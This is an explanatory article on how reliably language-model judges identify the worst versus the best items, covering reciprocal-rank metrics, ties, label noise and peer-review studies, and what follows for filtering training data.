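# Are language-model judges better at spotting bad examples than at choosing the best ones, and what follows for filtering training data?

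## What does a language-model judge do, and what would it mean to be better at spotting bad examples?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then on smaller sets of examples that show the behaviour they want. The choice of examples matters at both stages, but there are far too many for people to read. Developers therefore often instruct another language model to rate each example, and use the ratings to decide which to keep. A language model used this way is called a judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Judges also compare chatbots and pick one answer out of several. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) attributes their appeal mostly to cost and flexibility, because a judge is much cheaper than a panel of people and developers can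 change its criteria just by giving it a new instruction.

Someone with a set of rated examples can delete only the lowest-rated ones or keep only the highest-rated ones. If judges were more reliable at the bottom of the scale than at the top, deleting the worst would seem safer. That inference combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### One question, four answers

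Suppose the question is "Why is January colder than July in Canada?" and four answers come back:

- A: The Earth's axis is tilted. In January the northern half leans away from the Sun, so sunlight strikes Canada at a low angle and the days are short.
- B: The Earth's axis is tilted, so in January sunlight strikes Canada at a lower angle.
- C: The Earth's axis is tilted, which puts Canada much farther from the Sun in January.
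- D: The Earth is farther from the Sun in January.

A and B are both correct, but A is more complete. C names the right cause, the tilt, but explains it wrongly, because the tilt barely changes Canada's distance from the Sun. D is false because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. The correct order from best to worst is therefore A, B, C, D, and C and D are bad answers.

In pointwise judging, the judge is given the question, answer C and an instruction such as "score this from 1 to 10 for correctness", and returns a number. It doesn't see A or B, so it can only check C against what it has learned about the seasons. In pairwise judging, the judge compares C with one other answer at a time and picks the better of the two. C should lose to A and B and beat D. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so careful users run each pair twice with the order swapped, which means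 twelve calls for the six pairs that four answers make. In listwise judging, all four answers go into one prompt and the judge returns them in order, which should put C third. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes all three methods as one function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where C₁ to Cₙ are the candidates and R is the result. Pointwise judging is the case n = 1, pairwise is n = 2 and listwise is anything larger.

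Li and colleagues warn that the formats are not interchangeable. A judge that scores A 8 and C 6 may not pick A when it compares the two directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, as the judge. Its single scores conflicted with its pairwise choices in about 23% of cases, and about 15% of the groups they checked contained a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) or a contradictory set of ties.

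Part of that conflict comes only from coarse scoring, because Wang and colleagues count it as a conflict when a judge gives two answers equal scores and then prefers one of them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about twenty distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, it gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time, but declared a tie only 3.9% of the time when asked directly which was better. Results about judges that compare answers are therefore weak evidence about judges that score them, and filters for training data mostly need scores.

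### Three claims that come apart

"Judges are better at spotting bad examples" can mean at least three things. The ranking claim is that, among several items, the judge ranks the worst one more accurately than the best one. (Reciprocal rank, a score based on the position the judge gives to the best item, measures accuracy on the best item, and its reversed form measures accuracy on the worst.) The flagging claim is that, given a single item and a cut-off, the judge reliably flags the item if it is bad. The training claim is that deleting the items the judge rates low improves a different model, the one trained on the data, more than keeping only the items the judge rates high.

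Two hypothetical judges illustrate the difference between ranking answers and flagging bad ones. Both score the four answers from 1 to 10, and the user deletes any answer that scores below 5.

| Answer | True quality | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good, the best | 8 | 9 |
| B | good | 9 | 8 |
| C | bad | 7 | 2 |
| D | bad, the worst | 6 | 3 |

The lenient judge correctly puts D last but wrongly prefers B to A. If it did this over thousands of questions, the ranking claim would be true of it, but it would still never delete anything. The strict judge finds the best answer but puts the two worst in the wrong order, so the ranking claim is false of it. The flagging claim is true of it, because it flags exactly the two bad answers.

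Neither profile is enough to establish the training claim. Suppose one user of the lenient judge deletes the lowest-rated answer, leaving A, B and C, while another keeps the top two, A and B. Selecting the best gives cleaner data here, even though the judge is more accurate at the bottom of its ranking, because confusing two good answers does almost no harm. If the judge had also scored C and D below 5, deleting everything it flagged would leave the same two answers as keeping its top two, so neither policy would be better.

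The training claim can also be true when the judge has no skill. Suppose the judge scores answers at random, and there are 10,000 questions with four answers each. Deleting the lowest-rated answer to each question leaves 30,000 examples, while keeping only the highest-rated leaves 10,000 of the same average quality. A model that benefits from more data will do better on the larger set. An experiment on the training claim has to account for this difference in size before anyone can credit the judge.

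A filter can remove mostly bad items and still bring little benefit, as a study of programming tasks shows. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model earns a reward when its fix passes hidden tests. The starting model never solved 77 of the 512 tasks in their sample, and 57 of those 77 had a test that rejects correct fixes. Yet when the team replaced all 77 with other tasks from the same pool and trained on the result, the model scored no higher on average over two benchmarks. Their training method learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so the model learns almost nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did affect training, but a filter that removes only never-solved tasks leaves those in. When the team instead trained on tasks that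 had passed a full audit, with size and difficulty matched, scores rose by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. The filter here used pass rates instead of a judge, but with either method, which bad items are removed can matter more than how many.

The quality gap, meaning the difference in true quality between the items being compared, complicates the ranking claim. If D had been obvious nonsense, nearly any judge would have put it last, and we would learn little about the judge's ability to spot ordinary errors. Landesberg's data included one deliberately unhelpful answer per question. GPT-5's scores ordered that answer and an ordinary one correctly in 98.2% of the pairs where the scores differed, compared with 67.6% for pairs of ordinary answers. A deliberately bad answer is easy to spot, so a fair comparison of the two ends of a ranking has to account for how far each end is in quality from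 its neighbours.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three measures are enough to test how well a judge flags bad items. Recall on bad items is the share of bad items that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags. Precision on bad items is the share of flagged items that are truly bad.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) work through an example from safety testing at Meta in which 83 of 1,000 responses break the rules. One judge flags 63 of the 83 bad responses and 133 of the 917 acceptable ones, which gives it a recall of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.15. Its precision is 0.32, because only 63 of the 196 responses it flags are bad. A second judge flags 47 bad responses and 69 good ones, so it has a lower recall (0.57), a lower false-alarm rate (0.08) and a higher precision (0.41). Collot and colleagues prefer the first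 judge because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and for that purpose the two kinds of error count equally. Someone cleaning a dataset may weigh them differently. Using the first judge means discarding 133 good items to remove 63 bad ones, which is acceptable if data is plentiful and bad items do real harm, but wasteful otherwise.

Precision also depends on how common bad items are, while recall and the false-alarm rate, in principle, do not. If only 100 of 10,000 items are bad, the first judge, at the same recall and false-alarm rate, catches 76 of them but also flags nearly 1,500 good items, so its precision drops to about 5%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which studies the 21 judges that the education company MagicSchool runs on its product, reports that once real failures become rare, false alarms swamp them even at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

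Readers who go to the original papers will meet a trap in the vocabulary. Statistics calls one class "positive", and many papers on judges give that name to the valid items. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, do so in a test of 14 models that judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They report true positive rates mostly above 96% and true negative rates typically below 25%. Here a "true negative" is a bad item correctly rejected, so the second figure is recall on bad items: most of these judges missed three bad items in four or more. Overall accuracy hides this. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Such a judge would also award every model under test a perfect score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, whatever the truth. (Why judges approve so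 much is partly a matter of where they put the cut-off.)

The phrase "false positive" is even more confusing, because papers use it for opposite errors. Zhang and colleagues use it for a wrong program that passes its tests, while *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* uses it for a good item that a judge flags. The terms correspond as follows.

| Quantity | Name if "bad" is the positive class | Name if "valid" is the positive class |
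|---|---|---|
| Recall on bad items | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate | specificity, true negative rate |
| False-alarm rate | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Precision on bad items | precision | negative predictive value |

### Who decides what is bad

Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing which items are bad. In the Canadian example, we know this from astronomy. In practice, researchers measure a judge against reference labels from crowd workers, experts or automatic checks, each of which makes its own errors.

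Crowd workers are cheap enough to give several opinions per item, but they may be measuring something different from what experts measure. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) took 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had each rated, and compared both panels with the same judge. The judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd was not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. Narayanan cannot say what caused the difference, but both panels would have passed the usual check that raters agree among themselves.

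Expert labelling takes more time. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling feedback from five additional models takes about 200 person-hours. Experts also don't always agree. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked physics solutions, and any two of them agreed about 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

Checking answers against a known solution or a test can still produce wrong labels, although it appears to avoid relying on opinion. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, from questions with known solutions. They reasoned that crowd workers facing a hard problem may favour whatever sounds plausible or runs longer. Their automatic checker still marked some correct answers wrong over formatting, and they had to remove those. Answer keys contain mistakes too. Yeadon and colleagues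 closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard problems, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Of the 237 model-written solutions they went on to study, 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a check on the final answer would label all 24 good. Software tests also mislabel answers. Zhang and colleagues audited the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, and that about a quarter of the distinct programs that passed were wrong.

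Label errors distort some measurements more than others. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) used simulations to show that an imperfect reference distorts recall and precision by an amount that depends on how rare the positive class is. Suppose a perfect judge flags exactly the 100 bad items in a set of 2,000, but the reference labels are wrong on a random 5% of items. The labels then mark as bad 95 of the 100 bad items and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, 190 in total. The judge flagged only 95 of these 190, so its measured recall is 0.50 on bad items and above 0.99 on good items. These figures would make a perfect judge look poor at finding bad items.

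Something like this probably explains a result in Tang and Qu's (2026) *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They tested three judges on 348 pairs of English sentences, each with an official label for the more acceptable sentence, and counted a pair as bad when at most half of about twenty raters backed the label. When the judges chose between the two sentences, they agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but found only 9 to 20% of the bad pairs. When they rated each sentence separately, they found 38 to 52%, with more false alarms. That is close to the 47% found by a single human rater. Ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at just 0.54, so no judge could have scored near 100%. The set also had only 19 bad pairs, so these percentages are rough.

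Some items may have no right label. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports full agreement among five raters on only about a quarter of its items, and its judge scored better where the raters agreed more. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that forcing a single verdict onto ambiguous items can lead a team to pick a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one it should have chosen. Earlier work reviewed in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that judges and people disagree mostly on pairs of similar quality, where people also disagree with one another. So when several answers are good, the label "best" may rest on a narrow and unstable majority, and some of a judge's apparent failures to find the best answer will be cases where the raters could not identify it either.

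## How do reciprocal rank and reversed reciprocal rank measure the two ends of a ranking?

In the Canadian example, the true order was A, B, C, D. The lenient judge ranked the answers B, A, C, D, and the strict judge ranked them A, B, D, C. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the truly best answer, counted from the top. The lenient judge put A second and gets 1/2, while the strict judge put it first and gets 1. Reversed reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the truly worst answer, counted from the bottom. The lenient judge put D last and gets 1, while the strict judge put it second from last and gets 1/2.

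The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and its reversed form are the averages of these numbers over N prompts:

MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/r

reversed MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(n + 1 − w)

Here n is the number of items the judge ranks for a prompt, and r and w are the positions of the best and worst items, counted from the top. The term n + 1 − w is the worst item's position counted from the bottom.

MRR is a standard metric from research on search engines. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) traces it to a 1968 proposal to measure a search by the position of the first relevant result. In 1997, Kantor and Voorhees suggested using the reciprocal of that position, which gives most weight to changes near the top, where an impatient searcher looks. Falling from first place to second lowers the score by 1/2, while falling from third to fourth lowers it by only 1/12. Reversed MRR counts positions from the bottom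 instead, so it gives most weight to changes there.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge ranks four answers to each of four prompts, and the true order is always a, b, c, d. The last column of the table gives Kendall's tau, a common measure of how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

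| Judge's ranking | Reciprocal rank of a | Reversed reciprocal rank of d | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| b a c d | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a c b d | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| c b a d | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| b a d c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

This judge is much better at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. We can mirror its errors, so that each mistake near the top happens at the same distance from the bottom, by swapping a with d and b with c in each ranking and then reversing the order. The four rankings become a b d c, a c b d, a d c b and b a d c. MRR is now 0.88 and reversed MRR is 0.58. Tau is still 0.42 because it depends only on the number of wrongly ordered pairs, and each one in the original rankings corresponds to exactly one in the mirrored rankings.

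If a paper reports only this kind of correlation, we therefore can't tell which of the two judges it tested. The difference is large for someone who wants to delete the worst answer to each prompt, because the first judge would correctly identify that answer three times out of four and its mirror image would do so only one time out of four.

### What guessing would score

A judge that ranks n items at random is equally likely to put the best one in any position, so its expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. The *InverseHarmonicMeanRank* page in the documentation of PyKEEN, a machine-learning library, gives this formula and the variance. The expected reversed reciprocal rank is the same.

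| Items per prompt | Chance level of either metric | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

So the judge's MRR of 0.58 in the worked example is barely better than guessing. One way to show this is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide the result by the difference between 1 and the chance level. On that scale, the judge scores 0.13 at the top of the ranking and 0.74 at the bottom. Comparing results from lists of different lengths requires a correction like this, because an MRR of 0.6 is slightly below chance with three items and well above it with eight.

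Random guessing can also be too weak a baseline. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) used MRR for a different purpose. It ranked eight styles of reasoning by how strongly each showed up in a model's internal activity, then checked whether the style that another model had assigned to the paragraph came near the top. Random order would score 0.34. But a fixed order that always put the most common style first scored between 0.49 and 0.59 without using the paragraph, and it beat the method under test on two of the four models.

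Tests of judges can have the same problem. If the worst answer is nearly always the shortest or from the same weak model, a judge can get a high reversed MRR just by detecting length or style. A simple rule such as "rank by length" is then a better baseline than chance, and it may score higher at one end of the ranking than at the other.

### Why two items are not enough

With only two items, MRR and reversed MRR are always equal. If the judge puts the best item first, the worst is last, and both reciprocal ranks are 1. If it puts the best item second, the worst is second from the bottom, and both are 1/2. These are the only possible rankings, so for a judge that orders a share p of the pairs correctly, MRR and reversed MRR both equal (1 + p)/2.

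A benchmark made of separate answer pairs, such as JudgeBench, therefore cannot show that a judge ranks the worst item more accurately than the best. A researcher could still use such pairs to test whether a judge is more accurate when comparing two bad answers than two good ones. That different comparison needs finer labels than "better" and "worse", and pairs with similar quality gaps.

Three items are enough for the two metrics to differ. If a is the best item and c the worst, the ranking b a c has a reciprocal rank of 1/2 and a reversed reciprocal rank of 1. The metrics are not independent, because a judge that puts the best item last cannot also put the worst item last. In random rankings of four items, their correlation is about 0.25, and it shrinks as lists get longer.

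### Ties in the judge's scores

Reciprocal rank requires an order, but many judges return scores, which can tie. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of single answers cluster near the top of the scale and that ties are widespread. Clustering at the top produces ties among the good answers but leaves the bad ones distinct, which matters a lot when comparing the two ends of a ranking.

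Take a judge that gives a, b and c a score of 8 and d a score of 5. Its reversed reciprocal rank is 1 whatever we do about ties. Its reciprocal rank depends on the rule for breaking them:

| Rule for tied items | Position of a | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: the highest position in the tie | 1 | 1 |
| Average position in the tie | 2 | 0.50 |
| Pessimistic: the lowest position in the tie | 3 | 0.33 |
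| Shuffle the tied items, averaged over many shuffles | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.61 |

This judge has no asymmetry under the optimistic rule and a large one under the pessimistic rule. PyKEEN supports optimistic, pessimistic and "realistic" ranks, while Keras's MeanReciprocalRank metric shuffles ties by default. Two teams could therefore run the same judge on the same answers and get different results because their software handles ties differently.

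Shuffling tied answers is the safest choice. A judge that gives all four answers the same score provides no information about their order, and under shuffling it averages 0.52, which is the chance level. The average-position rule places every answer at 2.5 and gives 0.40, which makes the same judge look worse than one that guesses. The riskiest option is to sort by score and leave tied answers in the order of the data file. If the file lists answers from best to worst, a judge that scores everything 8 will appear perfect at both ends.

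After shuffling, the judge in the table still has a gap of 0.39 between the two ends. The gap affects anyone who uses these scores, but it may come from the scale more than from the model's ability to tell good answers apart. GPT-5 tied on most of Landesberg's pairs when it scored answers singly and on very few when it compared them directly. Measuring again with direct comparisons, a finer scale, or repeated scoring would help separate the two explanations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* took ten ratings of each answer and found that even the most consistent judges deviated from their most frequent score about a quarter of the time. Averaging several ratings before ranking removes some of this noise and breaks many of the ties.

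### Several equally bad items

The reference labels may also tie. Suppose c and d are equally bad, which would be common in a dataset that labels examples only "good" or "bad". In that case, there are two ways to calculate reversed reciprocal rank, and they distort it in opposite directions.

One option is to follow the usual practice in search, where any relevant result counts, and use whichever bad item the judge ranks nearest the bottom. This makes the task easier. With four items, the expected reversed MRR of a judge that guesses rises from 0.52 to 0.72 if two are equally bad, and to 0.88 if three are. The judge in the worked example also had a reversed MRR of 0.88, but here guessing is enough to reach it. If the fourth item is the single best one, the guessing judge's expected MRR is still 0.52, so it appears to be far better at finding bad items than at finding the best one.

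The search convention also counts only one bad item. Diaz describes reciprocal rank as a "best-case" measure because it reflects the result for the most easily satisfied user, who needs only one relevant item. In reversed form, it gives the ranking c a b d a perfect score because d is at the bottom, even though c, which is just as bad, is at the top. Recall on bad items is more informative for a filter that is supposed to remove all of them.

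The other way is to label one of the equal items "worst" arbitrarily, which makes the task harder. If two items are equally bad, even a perfect judge can only guess which one we labelled, so its expected reversed MRR drops to 0.75. Ties at the top lower MRR in the same way, which may produce the asymmetry that researchers are looking for. For example, with three equally good answers, one of them arbitrarily labelled best, and one clearly bad answer, a perfect judge has an expected MRR of 0.61 and a reversed MRR of 1.

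A fair test therefore uses prompts with a unique best and worst item, or calculates a separate chance level and ceiling for each end. The quality gaps at the two ends should also be similar, because reciprocal rank depends only on the order of the items.

### First place, last place and best-worst scaling

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge puts the best item first, and bottom-1 accuracy is the share on which it puts the worst item last. In the worked example they are 0.25 and 0.75, and chance is 0.25 for both. These figures are easier to interpret than reciprocal ranks and correspond directly to decisions. Best-of-n selection, for example, keeps only the top answer, so it discards the best answer if the judge ranks it second. However, the figures leave out information about near misses. A judge that always puts the best of eight items second has a top-1 accuracy of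 zero, as does one that always puts it last, but their MRRs are 0.50 and 0.13. NIST, the US standards institute, reported both kinds of figure in its TREC search evaluations. Its *Known Item Search Evaluation* lists the number of times the target came first alongside MRR.

In best-worst scaling, a human or model annotator sees a small set of items and picks the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. With four items, this settles five of the six pairs. If a is best and d is worst, then a beats b, c and d, and b and c beat d, so only the order of b and c is unknown. Each item appears in several sets, and its score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of sets it appeared in.

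Because the annotator makes two choices, we can calculate agreement separately for "best" and "worst". Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, did this with Bavarian foresters' answers to an 1845 survey about how common various animals were. They arranged 1,000 of these answers in 2,000 sets of four, so that each answer appeared eight times, and gave the sets to three language models. Seven people also annotated 50 sets each. The table shows average agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

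| Annotators compared | Kappa for "best" | Kappa for "worst" |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| People with GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| People with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| People with Ministral-8B | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| The three models with one another | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Haider and colleagues note that the worst item seems easier to identify than the best, but suspect that this is an artefact of their data. Their caution is justified, because only GPT-4 does substantially better on the worst item, two of the five rows show the opposite pattern, and with 50 sets per person a single kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.09. "Best" here also meant the text that described the most abundant animal, so the result has little bearing on judgements of quality. The method can still be used for such judgements. Asking a judge for the best and worst item in each set takes little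 effort, tests both ends of the ranking, and avoids the coarse scores that produce ties.

### The dispute over averaging

Some researchers reject MRR altogether. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, put "Thou shalt not compute MRR" first in a list of ten commandments for information retrieval (IR). Reciprocal rank falls by 1/2 between first and second place, and by the same amount between second place and infinitely far down the list. Fuhr concludes that reciprocal ranks give only an order, like the labels "poor", "fair" and "good", and that averaging them is no more valid than averaging those labels. He would average the positions instead.

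Whether systems are compared by MRR or by average position can change which one looks better. In Fuhr's example, one search system finds the first relevant document at positions 1, 2 and 4 for three queries, and another finds it at position 2 every time. The first system has the higher MRR (0.58 against 0.50) but the worse average position (2.33 against 2).

Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (Moffat, 2023) summarises the position Moffat and Sakai share, which is that researchers may assign any numbers to search results and average them, provided the numbers reflect how people use the results. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) had already argued for this with the example of an invented university that pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The steps are uneven and an "average professor"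 is meaningless, but the average salary is meaningful because a dollar is worth the same at every grade. On this view, reciprocal ranks are like salaries, and averaging them makes sense if a correct result in first place is worth twice as much to the user as one in second place and three times as much as one in third.

The dispute has affected how papers are reviewed. Moffat recounts that in November 2022 the chairs of a European information retrieval conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that included an objection like Fuhr's.

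Moffat's defence is persuasive for search, where the values reflect how a plausible user behaves, but weaker for judges. In best-of-n selection with four answers, ranking the best answer first is worth 1 and ranking it anywhere else is worth 0. For a filter that deletes the lower half of four answers, ranking the worst answer in either of the bottom two places is worth 1 and ranking it higher is worth 0. Neither pattern matches the reciprocal-rank values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so a reciprocal rank is at best a compromise between different uses of the judge.

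MRR and average position can disagree about which end of a ranking a judge handles better, as Fuhr's numbers show. If a judge ranks four answers to each of three prompts as a b d c, b a d c and b c d a, where a is the best answer and d the worst, then the best is at positions 1, 2 and 4 from the top and the worst is always second from the bottom. The judge is better at the top by MRR, 0.58 against 0.50, but better at the bottom by average position, 2 against 2.33, where lower is better. A claim about asymmetry is therefore much safer if it also holds for average positions and for top-1 and bottom-1 accuracy. It does in the first worked example, where the average positions are 2.0 for the best answer and 1.25 for the worst.

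### Is the gap larger than luck?

A more practical weakness of reciprocal rank is that it takes few values. NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide on an early question-answering contest, notes that the metric has "only 6 possible values per question", and a judge that ranks four answers can get only four. Good systems therefore tie most of the time. Diaz compared pairs of systems on the same requests in 18 collections of search and recommendation results, and their reciprocal ranks were equal in 15% to 81% of cases, depending on the collection. The highest figure came from a 2021 collection in which many systems already put a relevant document first.

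Diaz breaks ties by looking at the second relevant item, then the third, and so on. This brought ties below 5% in all 15 search collections and usually revealed more statistically significant differences between systems. It doesn't help when each prompt has one best and one worst answer, because there is no second item to look at. The ceiling also remains in that case. If a judge gets both ends right on 90 of 100 prompts, any difference between its scores at the two ends must come from the other ten.

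The bootstrap resamples the prompts to show how much of a measured gap could be due to luck. Each prompt's difference is the reversed reciprocal rank of the worst item minus the reciprocal rank of the best. The bootstrap draws as many prompts as there were originally, at random and with replacement, and averages their differences. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an interval for the true gap. If the interval excludes zero, luck in the choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation for the measured gap.

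Each draw should take a whole prompt, because the prompt's two reciprocal ranks come from the same ranking and partly constrain each other. Fuhr warns against a related mistake in search experiments, which is to treat 50 queries with ten results each as 500 independent observations. Only the 50 queries are independent, so a calculation based on 500 understates the uncertainty. For the same reason, prompts that are near-copies of one another should be drawn as a group.

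In the worked example, the four differences are 1/2, 0, 2/3 and 0, with a mean of 0.29. One resample in 16 contains only the two prompts with no difference, so the 95% interval includes zero, and four prompts are too few to establish even a gap of this size. If the same pattern of errors continued over 40 prompts, the interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.38. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. With 100 prompts of four items each, a judge that ranks at random will show a gap of more than 0.07 in either direction about one time in 20.

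## Do judges place the worst item more accurately than the best?

No published study appears to report both MRR and reversed MRR for language models judging quality. A few studies measure the two ends of a ranking in some other way, or publish enough detail to calculate both figures. Some rank items, such as single answers or documents, while others rank systems, such as chatbots or search engines. The evidence on items matters more here because a training-data filter deletes items, but that evidence is thin and only partly supports the claim.

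### Papers, passages and test questions

The best-worst scaling of Bavarian wildlife reports by Haider and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. The team suspected that the worst item seemed easier to identify only because of the data, and the figures for individual annotators support this. Two of the seven annotators are paired only with each other, which suggests that they labelled one batch of 50 sets and the other five labelled another. These two agreed with each other more about the best item (0.73) than about the worst (0.55), and GPT-4 also agreed with both of them more about the best. With each of the other five, GPT-4 agreed more about the worst. Since the model and the task stayed the same, whether the best or the worst item was easier to identify probably depended on the texts.

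*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) scores the two ends of a scale separately. Twenty-five open models rated reading-comprehension questions by how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. If we read the scores as overlap, on average 19% of the questions in a model's lowest-rated fifth belonged to the true lowest fifth, and 17% of those in its highest-rated fifth belonged to the true highest fifth. Picking at random would give 20%. The models showed no skill at either end, so we can't tell from this study which end is easier for a judge that has some skill.

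Peer review provides better material. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and grades submissions. Its 2026 records list about 8,400 rejected papers, 5,100 accepted as posters and 224 as talks, called orals. If bad items are easier to spot than excellent ones, a judge should separate rejected papers from posters better than it separates posters from orals.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared 100 papers from each grade, matched by topic. Three models each reviewed every paper once and gave it an overall rating without seeing the conference's decision. The table shows the median ratings.

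| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated posters significantly higher than rejected papers, but none rated orals significantly higher than posters. The human reviewers separated both pairs of grades. Their median scores differed by similar amounts, 1.33 points between rejected papers and posters and 1.17 between posters and orals, so a wider quality gap at the bottom doesn't obviously explain why the models did worse at the top.

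The comparison favours the human reviewers, however. The conference bases its decisions largely on their ratings, so those ratings were bound to track the grades. The human figure for each paper is also an average over several people, whereas each model gave only one rating. The models also avoided both ends of the scale, which leaves many posters and orals tied. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the test may have been weaker than the sample size suggests. The published test statistics for accepted against rejected papers fit a comparison of 100 papers with 50, not 200 with 100.

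The pattern also appears on a finer scale. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tests AIPR, a reviewing tool that Georgantas develops, on 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals from the same conference. The tool used GPT-5.4-mini and scored each paper from 0 to 100. Georgantas reports how many rejected papers, posters and orals fell into each of five score bands. From these counts, we estimate that the tool ranked a random poster above a random rejected paper about 79% of the time, counting ties as half, but a random oral above a random poster only about 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With only 50 orals, the true value of the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Both estimates are probably a little low, because the bands hide differences between the papers within them.

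The tool could pick out acceptable papers about as reliably as unacceptable ones, but it had difficulty telling excellent papers from acceptable ones. Half of the papers in the sample had been rejected and half accepted. In the lowest band, 90% of papers had been rejected, and in the highest, 82% had been accepted. The uncertainty intervals for these figures overlap, and the highest band was also larger (84 papers against 59), which makes it harder to fill with only accepted papers.

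Finding bad papers is also easier than finding the very worst ones. Georgantas had the larger GPT-5.4 score 100 of the same papers, and the conference had rejected all 15 papers in the model's lowest band. But only 59% of the papers in the smaller model's lowest fifth were also in the larger model's lowest fifth. Two versions of one tool can therefore both find papers that deserve rejection but disagree about which are worst. This disagreement may not matter to a user who wants to delete bad items, but it does matter for whether judges can place the worst item accurately.

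Some of the judges' errors on the best papers may come from the reference labels. Georgantas cites experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, which suggest that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review were repeated. The same experiments found that reviewers reject weak work reliably but rank strong work poorly, so whether a paper is labelled "oral" may depend partly on luck. The peer-review results are still the best item-level evidence for the claim, but they come from a single conference and compare grades of paper. Neither study asked a judge to order a short list with one known best and one known worst item.

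*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compares search passages of different relevance grades. Four models chose the more relevant of two passages, and a pair counted as a tie if the choice changed when the order was swapped. Ties were more common between the best and merely acceptable passages than between the best and unacceptable ones. This fits the idea that the top of a scale is hard to judge, but the best and acceptable grades are also closer together by definition. A fair test of the two ends would compare the tie rate for best and acceptable passages with the rate for acceptable and unacceptable ones. More surprisingly, the models failed to separate the best passages from the unacceptable ones in nearly a third of cases. They rarely preferred the unacceptable passage outright, but a ranking built from such comparisons would often leave a bad item level with the best one.

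### Chatbots and search engines

A system's score averages the judge's verdicts on many outputs, so random errors mostly cancel out while consistent biases remain. A judge can therefore rank systems well even if it is unreliable on single items.

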